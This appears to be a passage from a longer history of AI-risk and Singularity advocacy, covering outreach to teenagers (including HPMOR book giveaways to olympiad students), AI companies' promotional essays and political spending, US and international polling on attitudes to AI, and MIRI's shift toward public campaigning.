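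The student also assumed that capable people who stayed to listen would reduce the risk. Hassabis and Legg, who were starting DeepMind, were at the Summit that weekend.

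## Outreach to teenagers and students

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, made the case for recruiting young mathematicians and programmers. He argued that they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, were better at inventing new mathematics, and had less reputation to lose because they were "not yet entrenched in careers and status games". Muehlhauser wanted researchers, but people who hoped to spread the idea more widely also looked to the young. The movement itself was young, and Yudkowsky had planned his pamphlet at 17.

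### Arguments for and against

Some evidence suggests that young people's beliefs are less settled. In 1989 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin compared Americans' answers to election surveys taken years apart, and found that political attitudes were least stable between the ages of 18 and 25. In *Teenage Rationalists and Changing Your Mind*, a LessWrong reader who had started on the site's main essays at 16 wrote that giving up lifelong beliefs was easy, despite expecting an ordeal, and said the same was true of other clever teenagers who heard these ideas. But someone who adopts a new worldview in a few weeks may drop it just as quickly, or take up a worse one.

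Teenagers also have yet to choose careers, so one book can redirect 40 years of work. A 16-year-old who read about superintelligence in 2010 is now 32 and could be running a research team. But one who reads about it in 2026 will finish a first degree in about 2032, which is too late to help if superintelligence arrives first. Teenagers can vote much sooner than they can do research, so if superintelligence is expected soon, telling them about policy is more useful than training them as scientists.

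Promoters of the Singularity could add that the young have the most to gain, because they have the best chance of living to see it. But young people also have more reason than old people to want caution, if they consider only their own interests. A healthy 16-year-old can expect about 60 more years without any help from a superintelligence, and would lose them all if one killed everybody. A 75-year-old would lose perhaps 12 years, and may die before a slower project finds a cure for ageing.

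It is also debatable whether adults should recruit minors to a cause at all. Teenagers have less experience of persuasive strangers, and the recruiter often has something to gain. EA for Jews, a group within effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), considered a course for Jewish children aged 11 to 13. Its *Outreach to young audiences bar bat mitzvah programme* listed expected difficulties, including resistance from parents, safeguarding, complicated ideas and the long wait before the children could act on them.

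Some LessWrong readers worried less about this. One suggested approaching children who had scored very well on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at about age 12, and reported that Duke University sold their names to anyone offering "a unique educational opportunity". *Establish a scholarship to collect information on young talent* proposed that the Singularity Institute fund a merit scholarship, partly as publicity and partly to collect information about applicants, who would have thought they were asking for help with their education. The proposer couldn't think of another school scholarship that existed mainly to gather information for its sponsor, and took that as a reason for caution.

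### A game, a lecture and a website

In September 2010, soon after the dispute about the Institute's reputation, a LessWrong reader suggested advertising to "teenage hackers" on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for cruel jokes. The reader proposed attracting them with a strategy game in which players try to upload their minds before a hostile AI turns the universe into paper clips.

Another reader pointed out that the plot made no sense, because the computer holding the uploaded player is part of the universe and would become paper clips too. The more serious objection was that the game would teach the wrong thing. The reader argued that learning to reason well improves how people think about the future in general, whereas picking up Singularity stories only gives them a taste for a kind of fiction. The reader also said that the real work was mostly mathematics, so anyone who joined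 for a thrilling showdown would be disappointed, and doubted that 4chan's users would do long-term good. They had attacked Scientology only after it got an embarrassing video of Tom Cruise removed from YouTube, and they would lose interest if they sensed that somebody was using them. The first reader cheerfully admitted that the suggestion had not been thoughtful.

A better game might have done more than this reply allowed. In 2017 the designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. Hundreds of thousands of people played it within weeks. Players discover for themselves that a machine could destroy everything just by pursuing its goal, without hating anyone, a step in the argument that is hard to explain. It is not known whether many of them went on to read about AI.

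*High school lecture report* describes a pupil's attempt to teach reasoning directly, in a lunchtime talk to a school discussion group in September 2012. Six of the seven members came. The speaker asked them what truth was and got answers such as "truth is the meaning of life", which nobody could explain further. The group then argued about Newcomb's paradox, in which an almost infallible predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1 million in a second box only if it foresaw that the player would take the second box alone. The group split evenly between taking one box and taking both, and ran out of time. The speaker thought the talk had gone well and planned another for October. The talk cost nothing and the pupils enjoyed arguing, but it did not cover the Singularity, and the speaker's impression after one lunch break is weak evidence of lasting effects.

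Two months later, a high-school student proposed an online group for teenagers who read LessWrong, which would also help them start clubs at school. The student argued in *Proposal LessWrong for teenagers* that adolescence was the best time to train people to think, and that shy readers would find it easier to speak among people their own age. The student had already discussed the idea with Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning workshops and was a sister organisation of the Institute.

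Most objections came from people who had nothing against teenagers but did not want to separate them. One had read Hobbes and Machiavelli at 15 and would have avoided anything labelled for 15-year-olds. He also thought teenagers who complain about controlling parents learn more from someone who disagrees with them than from other teenagers. An existing Facebook group had only 23 members, too few to keep a forum active. A 16-year-old who had been reading the site since about 13 opposed the plan because good articles were already getting scarce.

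The supporters had a point about shyness. In *Welcome to LessWrong for highschoolers*, a 16-year-old who was trying to teach herself quantum mechanics doubted that she belonged, because her grade average was only 3.6 out of 4. When somebody asked teenagers what they wanted to read, a first-year university student wanted a careful comparison of expensive private universities and cheap public ones. Others wanted help with procrastination and friendships. These readers wanted to run their own lives better, and a movement that wanted them to save the world would have had to decide whether to help them do that first.

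### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

The reader who suggested the game thought only a game could beat the Institute's best publicity so far, a Harry Potter story. Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online, in instalments, between 2010 and 2015. In his version, a scientist has raised Harry, who investigates magic by experiment and resolves to end death. The book is about 660,000 words long and does not argue for the Singularity. It works more like the first-step documents of 2000, since readers who enjoy it can go on to Yudkowsky's other writing.

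In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin, of a Russian effective altruism group, asked for $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to participants in two school mathematics competitions, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, argued for the grant in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), writing that a substantial number of the best people in his community had joined because of the book, including some of the people giving out the money. He also argued that olympiad participants were exceptionally clever and had not yet chosen a university. He considered the team the weakest part of the proposal because he did not know Yagudin.

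The grant came to about $43 for each of the 650 participants. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said there was no evidence that this was a good use of money. The critic argued that other books explained effective altruism directly and cost less, that a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free, and that people who do well at mathematics olympiads have little need for lessons in logic. The defenders answered that the organisers had read the Harry Potter book, liked it and would hand it out, but would not hand out a book that looked like propaganda. They also thought that solving set problems is a different skill from judging which problems matter.

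Habryka had counted readers among people who had already joined, which does not show what share of readers join, but neither side dwelt on this flaw. Yudkowsky's rule from 2000 gives a rough idea. If 1 reader in 100 from a well-chosen audience becomes a helper, 650 books produce 6.5 helpers at about $4,300 each. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the whole grant produces less than one helper, at a cost of $43,000 per helper. Both figures assume that everyone finishes the book, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Even so, $4,300 would be cheap for a capable researcher, so the decision depends almost entirely on the share of readers who become helpers, which nobody had measured.

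The defenders were also unsure what they wanted. Habryka thought it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade school students to join the movement, and said the aim was to help them think. But he defended the book with evidence that it had brought people into the movement, and the application proposed adding a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality. Yagudin said he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist, because of the risk to the movement's reputation. Habryka relied on the adults responsible for the students to look after their interests. Those adults should therefore have known who was offering the prizes and why, even though a novel is a gentle form of persuasion that a student can choose not to read.

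A private donor paid before the fund's parent charity had decided. The pandemic then disrupted the second half of the plan. According to IMO 2020's *Important information about the winners of the Mariam Mirzakhani awards* (2020), the organisers broadcast the closing ceremony and posted some prizes to the winners. There seem to be no public figures on how many students received or read the book.

### What later programmes achieved

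A separate Russian project did publish some results. Mikhail Samin had raised money from the public to print 21,000 sets of the book in Russian, and in December 2022 he began sending spare sets to winners of science olympiads who asked for them. Delivery cost about $5 each. By January 2025 about 1,500 current and former students had received a set, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computing. Samin (2025) complained in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that hardly anyone had followed this up. Somebody had emailed a few of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, which offered school pupils scholarships of up to $50,000, and a couple of them had won places.

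Samin then asked recipients for their opinions. *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (May 2026) reports that more than half gave the books 10 out of 10. These very high scores came from people who had requested the book, usually after seeing science popularisers and literary critics recommend it and sometimes after already reading it, and who then chose to fill in a form. The scores measure how much they liked the book, not whether they did anything differently because of it. Medallists disagreed about its effect. One said the book was part of the reason he had gone into AI safety, while another saw no value in giving it to potential researchers. Samin has also offered about 1,700 past recipients a Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. This passes Yudkowsky's test for honest introductions because nothing in the first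 book is false, but few of the students could have guessed that requesting a story about a boy wizard might lead to an email about human extinction.

Summer camps cost more per student than books, but their results depend much less on chance. The Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition, for mathematically gifted school pupils, had run for three years without full-time staff when Open Philanthropy (2016) described it. Several of the people who ran it, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, became leading researchers in AI safety. By 2023, LessWrong's *Community Outreach* page listed similar camps for teenagers in Taiwan and Oxford. Pupils at a camp can question the instructors and see whether they are worth imitating, which is hard to do with a book.

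Outreach in ordinary schools has been less promising. Students for High Impact Charity, which taught effective giving in Canadian secondary schools, suspended its workshops in 2019. Pupils' survey answers had changed after a workshop, but few pupils stayed involved. This follow-through problem would probably be worse for the Singularity, because pupils can give a few dollars to charity but have no similarly easy way to act on what they learn about the Singularity.

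### When the idea frightens someone

In August 2014 a 16-year-old wrote to Nikola Danaylov, who ran Singularity Weblog. Her last year of school would begin in about ten hours, and she could not sleep because she was thinking about the Singularity. His article on why people should not fear it had made sense to her, but she was still afraid. She wanted to help, and said that every organisation she had contacted had ignored her. Danaylov published the letter with her first name in *Desperate search for relief in a time of anxiety* (2014) and said he had received a series of similar messages.

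One letter cannot show how common such fear is, or whether something else would have kept her awake that night, but it does show that reassurance can fail even when the reader accepts it. Danaylov replied kindly, with ten suggestions. He told her to dream big, prepare for failure, find a mentor and begin that day, and he recommended Singularity University, but he did not suggest talking to a parent, teacher or doctor about her anxiety. Anyone who writes about the end of the world for teenagers can expect letters like this and should decide beforehand how to answer them.

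She was right to ask for something to do. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined about a hundred studies of frightening health messages and found that fear changed people's behaviour most when the message also gave them an effective way to respond. Without one, people tended to react defensively. Messages about smoking can tell people to quit, but there was almost nothing a 16-year-old in 2014 could do about superintelligence.

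Researchers know more about fear of climate change than about fear of AI. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing to respond were more distressed. Climate change differs from AI in many ways, but in both cases older people are making the decisions. Telling young people that the adults in charge are reckless may upset them more than the danger itself. This is a reason to explain the uncertainty when warning them, and to tell them who is working on the problem, but not to hide a real danger.

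Fear can also lead to decisions that are hard to reverse. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. A recruiter would consider this a complete success. Whether it was good for her depends partly on a forecast that experts dispute, and if the forecast is wrong, she will lose more than the people who persuaded her.

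### What young people think of AI

Young people would be an easy audience for someone promoting the Singularity if they welcomed rapid change. Gallup asked Americans born from 1997 onwards how AI makes them feel, surveying ages 13 to 28 in 2025 and 14 to 29 in 2026. Respondents could name more than one emotion.

| Feeling about AI | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 42% | 41% |
| Angry | 31% | 22% |
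| Excited | 22% | 36% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 27% |

About half of the young people used AI at least once a week in both years, so a drop in use does not explain their loss of enthusiasm. Excitement fell by more than a third and anger rose, while anxiety hardly changed. Outreach designed in 2025 to ease young people's anxiety would not have addressed the anger that had grown by the following year.

School-age teenagers are more hopeful, at least about themselves. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and published the results in February 2026. 36% expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years, and 15% for the worse. For society, the figures were closer, at 31% and 26%. Many of the rest expected a mixture of good and bad.

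People looking for work are gloomier. In the Harvard Youth Poll of November 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 considered AI a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. They have some grounds for this. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Young people were attractive to recruiters because they still had careers to choose, but for the same reason they face the disruption first.

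Young people are not consistently more optimistic about AI than older people. In a 2025 Pew survey, 61% of adults under 30 thought that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. In a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

None of these polls covered the Singularity as Kurzweil or Yudkowsky described it in the 1990s, which included cures for ageing and minds far beyond human ones. A teenager who is angry about chatbots at school might still be delighted by a cure for cancer. But people judge promises about a technology partly by what it has done for them so far, so a speaker who tells a class of 17-year-olds that faster change will be wonderful should now expect them to ask about jobs before immortality.

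## The case for rapid change, from Kurzweil's books to AI companies' campaigns

Kurzweil was happy to put immortality first, and he reached far more people than the mailing lists did. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a *New York Times* bestseller, he predicted the defeat of disease and ageing, and wrote that in 2045 people would create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all the human minds of his day. He discussed the dangers at length in the eighth of nine chapters, where he argued for building defences instead of giving up the technologies. Readers therefore meet the benefits first, as Yudkowsky had recommended in 2000.

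The book is more than 600 pages long. A blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, called it the standard introduction but wrote that people on both sides wanted something shorter to give to newcomers. The blogger thought the Wikipedia article was too scattered and recommended a six-page version that Kurzweil had written for a magazine, *The Futurist*. That version was the nearest thing to the 1996 pamphlet.

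### Attention and agreement

In February 2011 *Time* put the Singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". A documentary about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, was also coming out. Danaylov, the blogger who later answered the frightened 16-year-old, argued that the mainstream news now regularly covered transhumanist ideas, and Kurzweil above all.

A writer for Futurismic, a science-fiction blog, replied that Danaylov was wrongly assuming that everyone read what he did. The writer doubted that one in ten people on a British street would recognise the words "transhumanism" and "singularity" or Kurzweil's name. A reader answered that his grandmother, in her seventies, had just mentioned Kurzweil and shown him *Time*. Neither had survey data, but two years later Pew asked Americans about living to 120, and over half had never heard of the idea.

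The Futurismic writer also expected attention to do some harm. Journalists look for a leader, so they would present Kurzweil's opinions as those of the whole movement, even though its members disagreed about nearly everything. The writer thought clever transhumanists were underestimating the public's capacity for "fear, disgust and ridicule". One commenter argued that better technology would not automatically give everyone a decent life, because the world could already afford to do that and had not.

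Another commenter liked Kurzweil's exact dates because they gave society a deadline, as President Kennedy had done for the moon landing. Unlike a forecaster, though, Kennedy could ask Congress for the money to meet his deadline. A forecaster's date mostly gives people a chance to be disappointed. Carrico wrote in *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), on his blog Amor Mundi, that enthusiasts tire when the moon bases and immortality pills fail to arrive, as he thought they always would. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than Carrico would have expected, although immortality pills have not arrived.

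### What the builders of AI promise

By the 2020s, the people describing the benefits of AI were often the ones building it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He wrote that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be, and that he concentrates on risks because they are the only obstacle to a good future. His main prediction was that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The blogger who quoted this in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) said the essay had already blown his mind a few times, though he had not finished it.

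In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could exist as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, he expected cures for diseases, including most cancers, by some time between 2031 and 2036. He also thought people might live to about 150. The essay also covers mental illness, poverty, government and the meaning of work. Amodei thought that distributing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort.

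Still, a tenfold acceleration is cautious by the standards of this subject. Amodei rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researcher is. He had also said little about AI's benefits before, partly because praise from the head of an AI company sounds like propaganda, and he avoided uploaded minds and space travel because talk of them makes people take the subject less seriously. He told readers who found his future tame that people can handle only so much change at once. Yudkowsky had given similar advice about future shock in 2000, but he used scientists with enhanced minds as a stand-in for something much stranger, while Amodei presented his cures as his actual forecast.

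Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a shorter and more soothing case in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was much less weird than one would expect. The earliest predictions in Xony's summary of his views, *Sam Altman on Singularity*, are AI that finds new insights in 2026 and robots that work in the real world in 2027. The first has come true. TechRadar highlighted his admission that jobs would go away, which he balanced with the promise that "we'll all get better stuff". To deal with risk, he proposed first solving the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue what people want) and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

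According to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), nearly 600,000 people read Altman's essay, whose thesis seemed to be that AI is "all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman mentioned both lost jobs and alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz made a better criticism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman made solving alignment the first step, but nobody knew how to do it. Even the sympathetic *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster, Please!, warned that Altman had his own interests at stake and that his persuasion began with the title. The title also fits poorly with his remark that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, because people who wanted a say in the matter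 would not find that gentle.

In 2026, leaders of AI companies mixed promises with warnings. In January, Amodei followed his earlier essay with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is mostly about the dangers. Altman was still welcoming the Singularity in August, but by the autumn leaders of AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared it would help China.

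### Advertising and elections

The industry also paid to reach people who don't choose to read essays. TechNet, a network of technology executives, put $25 million into educating the public about AI's benefits. *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* describes a first advertisement on how AI helps to solve the great problems of our time. A much larger effort, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

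Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) says the aim is a national policy that would override state laws. A former White House official then started a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.

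Apart from TechNet's, these campaigns had little to do with the future that Kurzweil and Amodei described. Their sponsors wanted a particular law or permission to build, and talked about jobs and beating China. A viewer could agree with all of this and still have no opinion on whether greater-than-human minds would be good.

Build American AI said that more than 500,000 people had joined it as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that asked people for their contact details and drew 10 to 12 million views. That is roughly a dollar per sign-up and one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. Yudkowsky had assumed that one reader in a thousand would help, but he counted only people likely to do some work. Brad Carson, who helps lead a rival group, called the list "vaporware".

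The group also approached social media influencers. Drawing on *WIRED*'s reporting, IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes offers of thousands of dollars a video, with scripts for praising American AI while cooking or looking after children and, later, for warning about China. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles, most of which favoured the industry. Few of their posts disclosed a sponsor. Undisclosed payment would fail even Yudkowsky's lenient test for honest introductions, since followers who learned about it would feel tricked by the influencer.

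In August 2026 Build American AI turned to promoting data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. It had about $50 million and began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Before the campaign began, 61% of adults opposed new data centres near them, up 12 points from March, according to an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center cited in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026).

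The November elections are the closest thing to a public test, though a poor one. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and whose donors include Amodei, spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates who were certain to win anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the vote that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

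The networks had fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, spending $21.3 million for and against him in a Democratic primary that he lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the spending that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was more than $4.1 million to support a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

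In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine defeats for the AI and cryptocurrency industries in the first twelve competitive races decided, but most of the industries' campaign money came from cryptocurrency. The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* points out that voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. Election results don't measure how an advertisement changed people's opinions of AI. That would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, and no sponsor seems to have published such a comparison.

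Advertisers have lowered their expectations for AI campaigns. A strategist quoted in Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* aimed for "a couple notches above apathy" and recommended showing uses that nobody could dislike, such as helping to rescue stray dogs. Another advised leaving out the word "AI". Yudkowsky left out "Extropian" in 1996 for much the same reason, but he kept "Singularity" because that was the idea he was promoting.

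### What adults think of AI

Most polls find more pessimists than optimists, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The table gives percentages of American adults in 2026.

| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive | Both equally, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40 | 16 | 44 |
| Pew, February | Effect on you over 20 years | 31 | 23 | 46 |
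| Gallup | More harm than good, or the reverse | 39 | 9 | 52 |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or good in your daily life | 53 | 34 | 13 |
| ABC, October | Good or bad for society | 57 | 42 | – |
| ABC, October | Good or bad for you | 49 | 50 | – |

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 people, let respondents answer that AI's good and bad effects would be equal. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offered the same option, and about half its respondents took it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) report larger numbers on both sides because their questions pushed people to choose between good and bad. A campaigner can therefore truthfully say that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, or that most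 do not, depending on the poll cited.

Trends are more informative, if the question stays the same. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The figure was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has changed little since. Excitement has halved, from 18% to 9%. Gallup's harm figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac's rose 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and was 53% in September. The industry's advertising has not visibly improved any of these numbers. Its opponents were advertising too, and *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes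 one $8 million campaign.

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. In April 2025 Pew published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The difference was even larger for work, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. Experts know more about AI, but they also chose it as a career and many earn well from it. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect on the country, compared with only 36% of women.

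Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States, although online samples in China include too many educated city-dwellers. One possible reason for the gap is that South Koreans and Chinese people have seen technology make their countries rich within a lifetime, which may persuade them more than any essay could. This is a guess, and differences in government, news coverage and politeness to pollsters could also contribute.

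### Why people who use AI still distrust it

Many Americans use AI despite widespread pessimism about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, 63% had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it.

Fear for jobs is the most popular explanation for concern about AI. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But general concern rose by only one point over the same two years. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses (63%) and the most likely to be more concerned than excited (59%). Most people that age don't have jobs. They may worry about their grandchildren's jobs, but fear for jobs clearly doesn't explain all of the concern.

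Distrust of the companies is just as widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, Branch (2026) blamed the leaders' own statements, since they had spent years warning that AI would replace jobs and might threaten humanity's existence, and the public "didn't cheer". This puts an honest company in a difficult position, because it should not drop warnings it believes in order to improve its image. But distrust alone does not make people pessimistic. In Pew's 2025 study, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%, yet most of them were optimists.

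The benefits may seem small or far away. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI, so many of them believe part of Amodei's promise. But they have to weigh a possible cure in the 2030s against a data centre that a company wants to build nearby this year. Even the benefits already available do not impress everyone. In the ABC poll, only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of human extinction (33%).

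Some people understand the promise, believe it and still object. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote a book about neural networks and worked mainly on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt whether he should be working on it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, agrees with the promoters that superintelligence would greatly speed up science. This worries him because small groups gain more power to do good and to do damage as people understand the world better. One day somebody may find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to cause a catastrophe. Making the AI obedient would not help if the person giving the orders belonged to a doomsday cult. To persuade Nielsen, a promoter would have to show that defences will improve faster than weapons, rather than list more cures.

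People can also welcome AI for themselves and fear its effect on society without contradicting themselves. In the ABC poll, 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 57% thought it was bad for society, so at least 7% must have held both opinions. An applicant who uses a chatbot to write 50 job applications in an evening gains an advantage, but if every applicant does the same, employers get more applications than they can handle and nobody is better off.

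### Waiting for the benefits

Promoters can reply that argument was never going to work and that people will change their minds when AI cures somebody they love. In vitro fertilization is a good precedent. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. The first was born in 1978, evidently healthy, and about 60% of Americans told Gallup that year that they approved of the procedure. Covid-19 vaccines are a less encouraging precedent. They arrived within a year and saved millions of lives, but Americans still divided over them along party lines.

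So far, experience with AI has not had the predicted effect. About six in ten chatbot users in Pew's February survey said chatbots helped their productivity, and only one in ten said they hurt it. Yet concern did not change between 2024 and 2026, while use rose by about half. News about layoffs or hacking may have offset the good impression. Promoters can also fairly say that the prediction has yet to be tested by a benefit as large as a cure for cancer.

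But Altman himself gave a reason to doubt that even cures would change people's minds for long. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that wonders become routine and then "table stakes", the minimum people expect. People who already expect a benefit are unlikely to accept a new risk out of gratitude for it.

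## MIRI's turn from researchers to the general public

MIRI was telling the public that AI companies had to stop, while the companies were advertising AI's benefits. In 2000, Yudkowsky had hoped that ordinary people might never need to hear about the project. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, explained why the organisation now wanted the public's attention.

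MIRI had lost hope in its own research. In December 2020, Nate Soares, who later became its president, wrote that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". ChatGPT and GPT-4 were then better than some staff had expected, and in autumn 2023 the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI.

But the public had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought the proposal didn't go far enough. He instead wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. In May the heads of the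 leading companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

Bourgon thought outreach was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed worse. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and should aim technical arguments at government scientists and company decision-makers. A commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to influence governments and would only discourage people from technical work.

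### Starting with the alarming part

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, set out the new approach in May 2024. MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It chiefly wanted to reach policymakers and their advisers, but elected politicians like to please voters, so MIRI needed to reach the general public too. Hibbard had given the public the same role in 2003, but Yudkowsky saw nothing worth voting on at the time.

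Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save her credibility for when it mattered. She replied that many organisations already did that, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Her main reason for rejecting the advice was that a mild warning would not lead to drastic action. Legislators are used to compromise, and she expected them to weaken any law until it was useless unless they really believed that AI would kill their children.

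This reverses the advice of 2000, when the first thing a newcomer read had to be harmless and the frightening ideas came later. Duleba's plan also had stages: somebody hears about MIRI on a talk show, looks up its website or a book, and then subscribes to a newsletter. But it put the frightening conclusion first and the technical detail later. This is more honest, because people who stop after the first stage have heard the main claim, though without most of the argument.

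MIRI also offers some hope for the long term. Duleba mentioned in a footnote that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human machines. Bourgon says that Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first enhance their own minds, perhaps by uploading, and then let those smarter humans work out how to make AI safe. Some supporters of a halt don't want this future. One commenter under Bourgon's post thought the right time for such machines was at least a century away, if it ever came. People who join MIRI's campaign because they dislike transhumanism may feel misled when they learn of these hopes.

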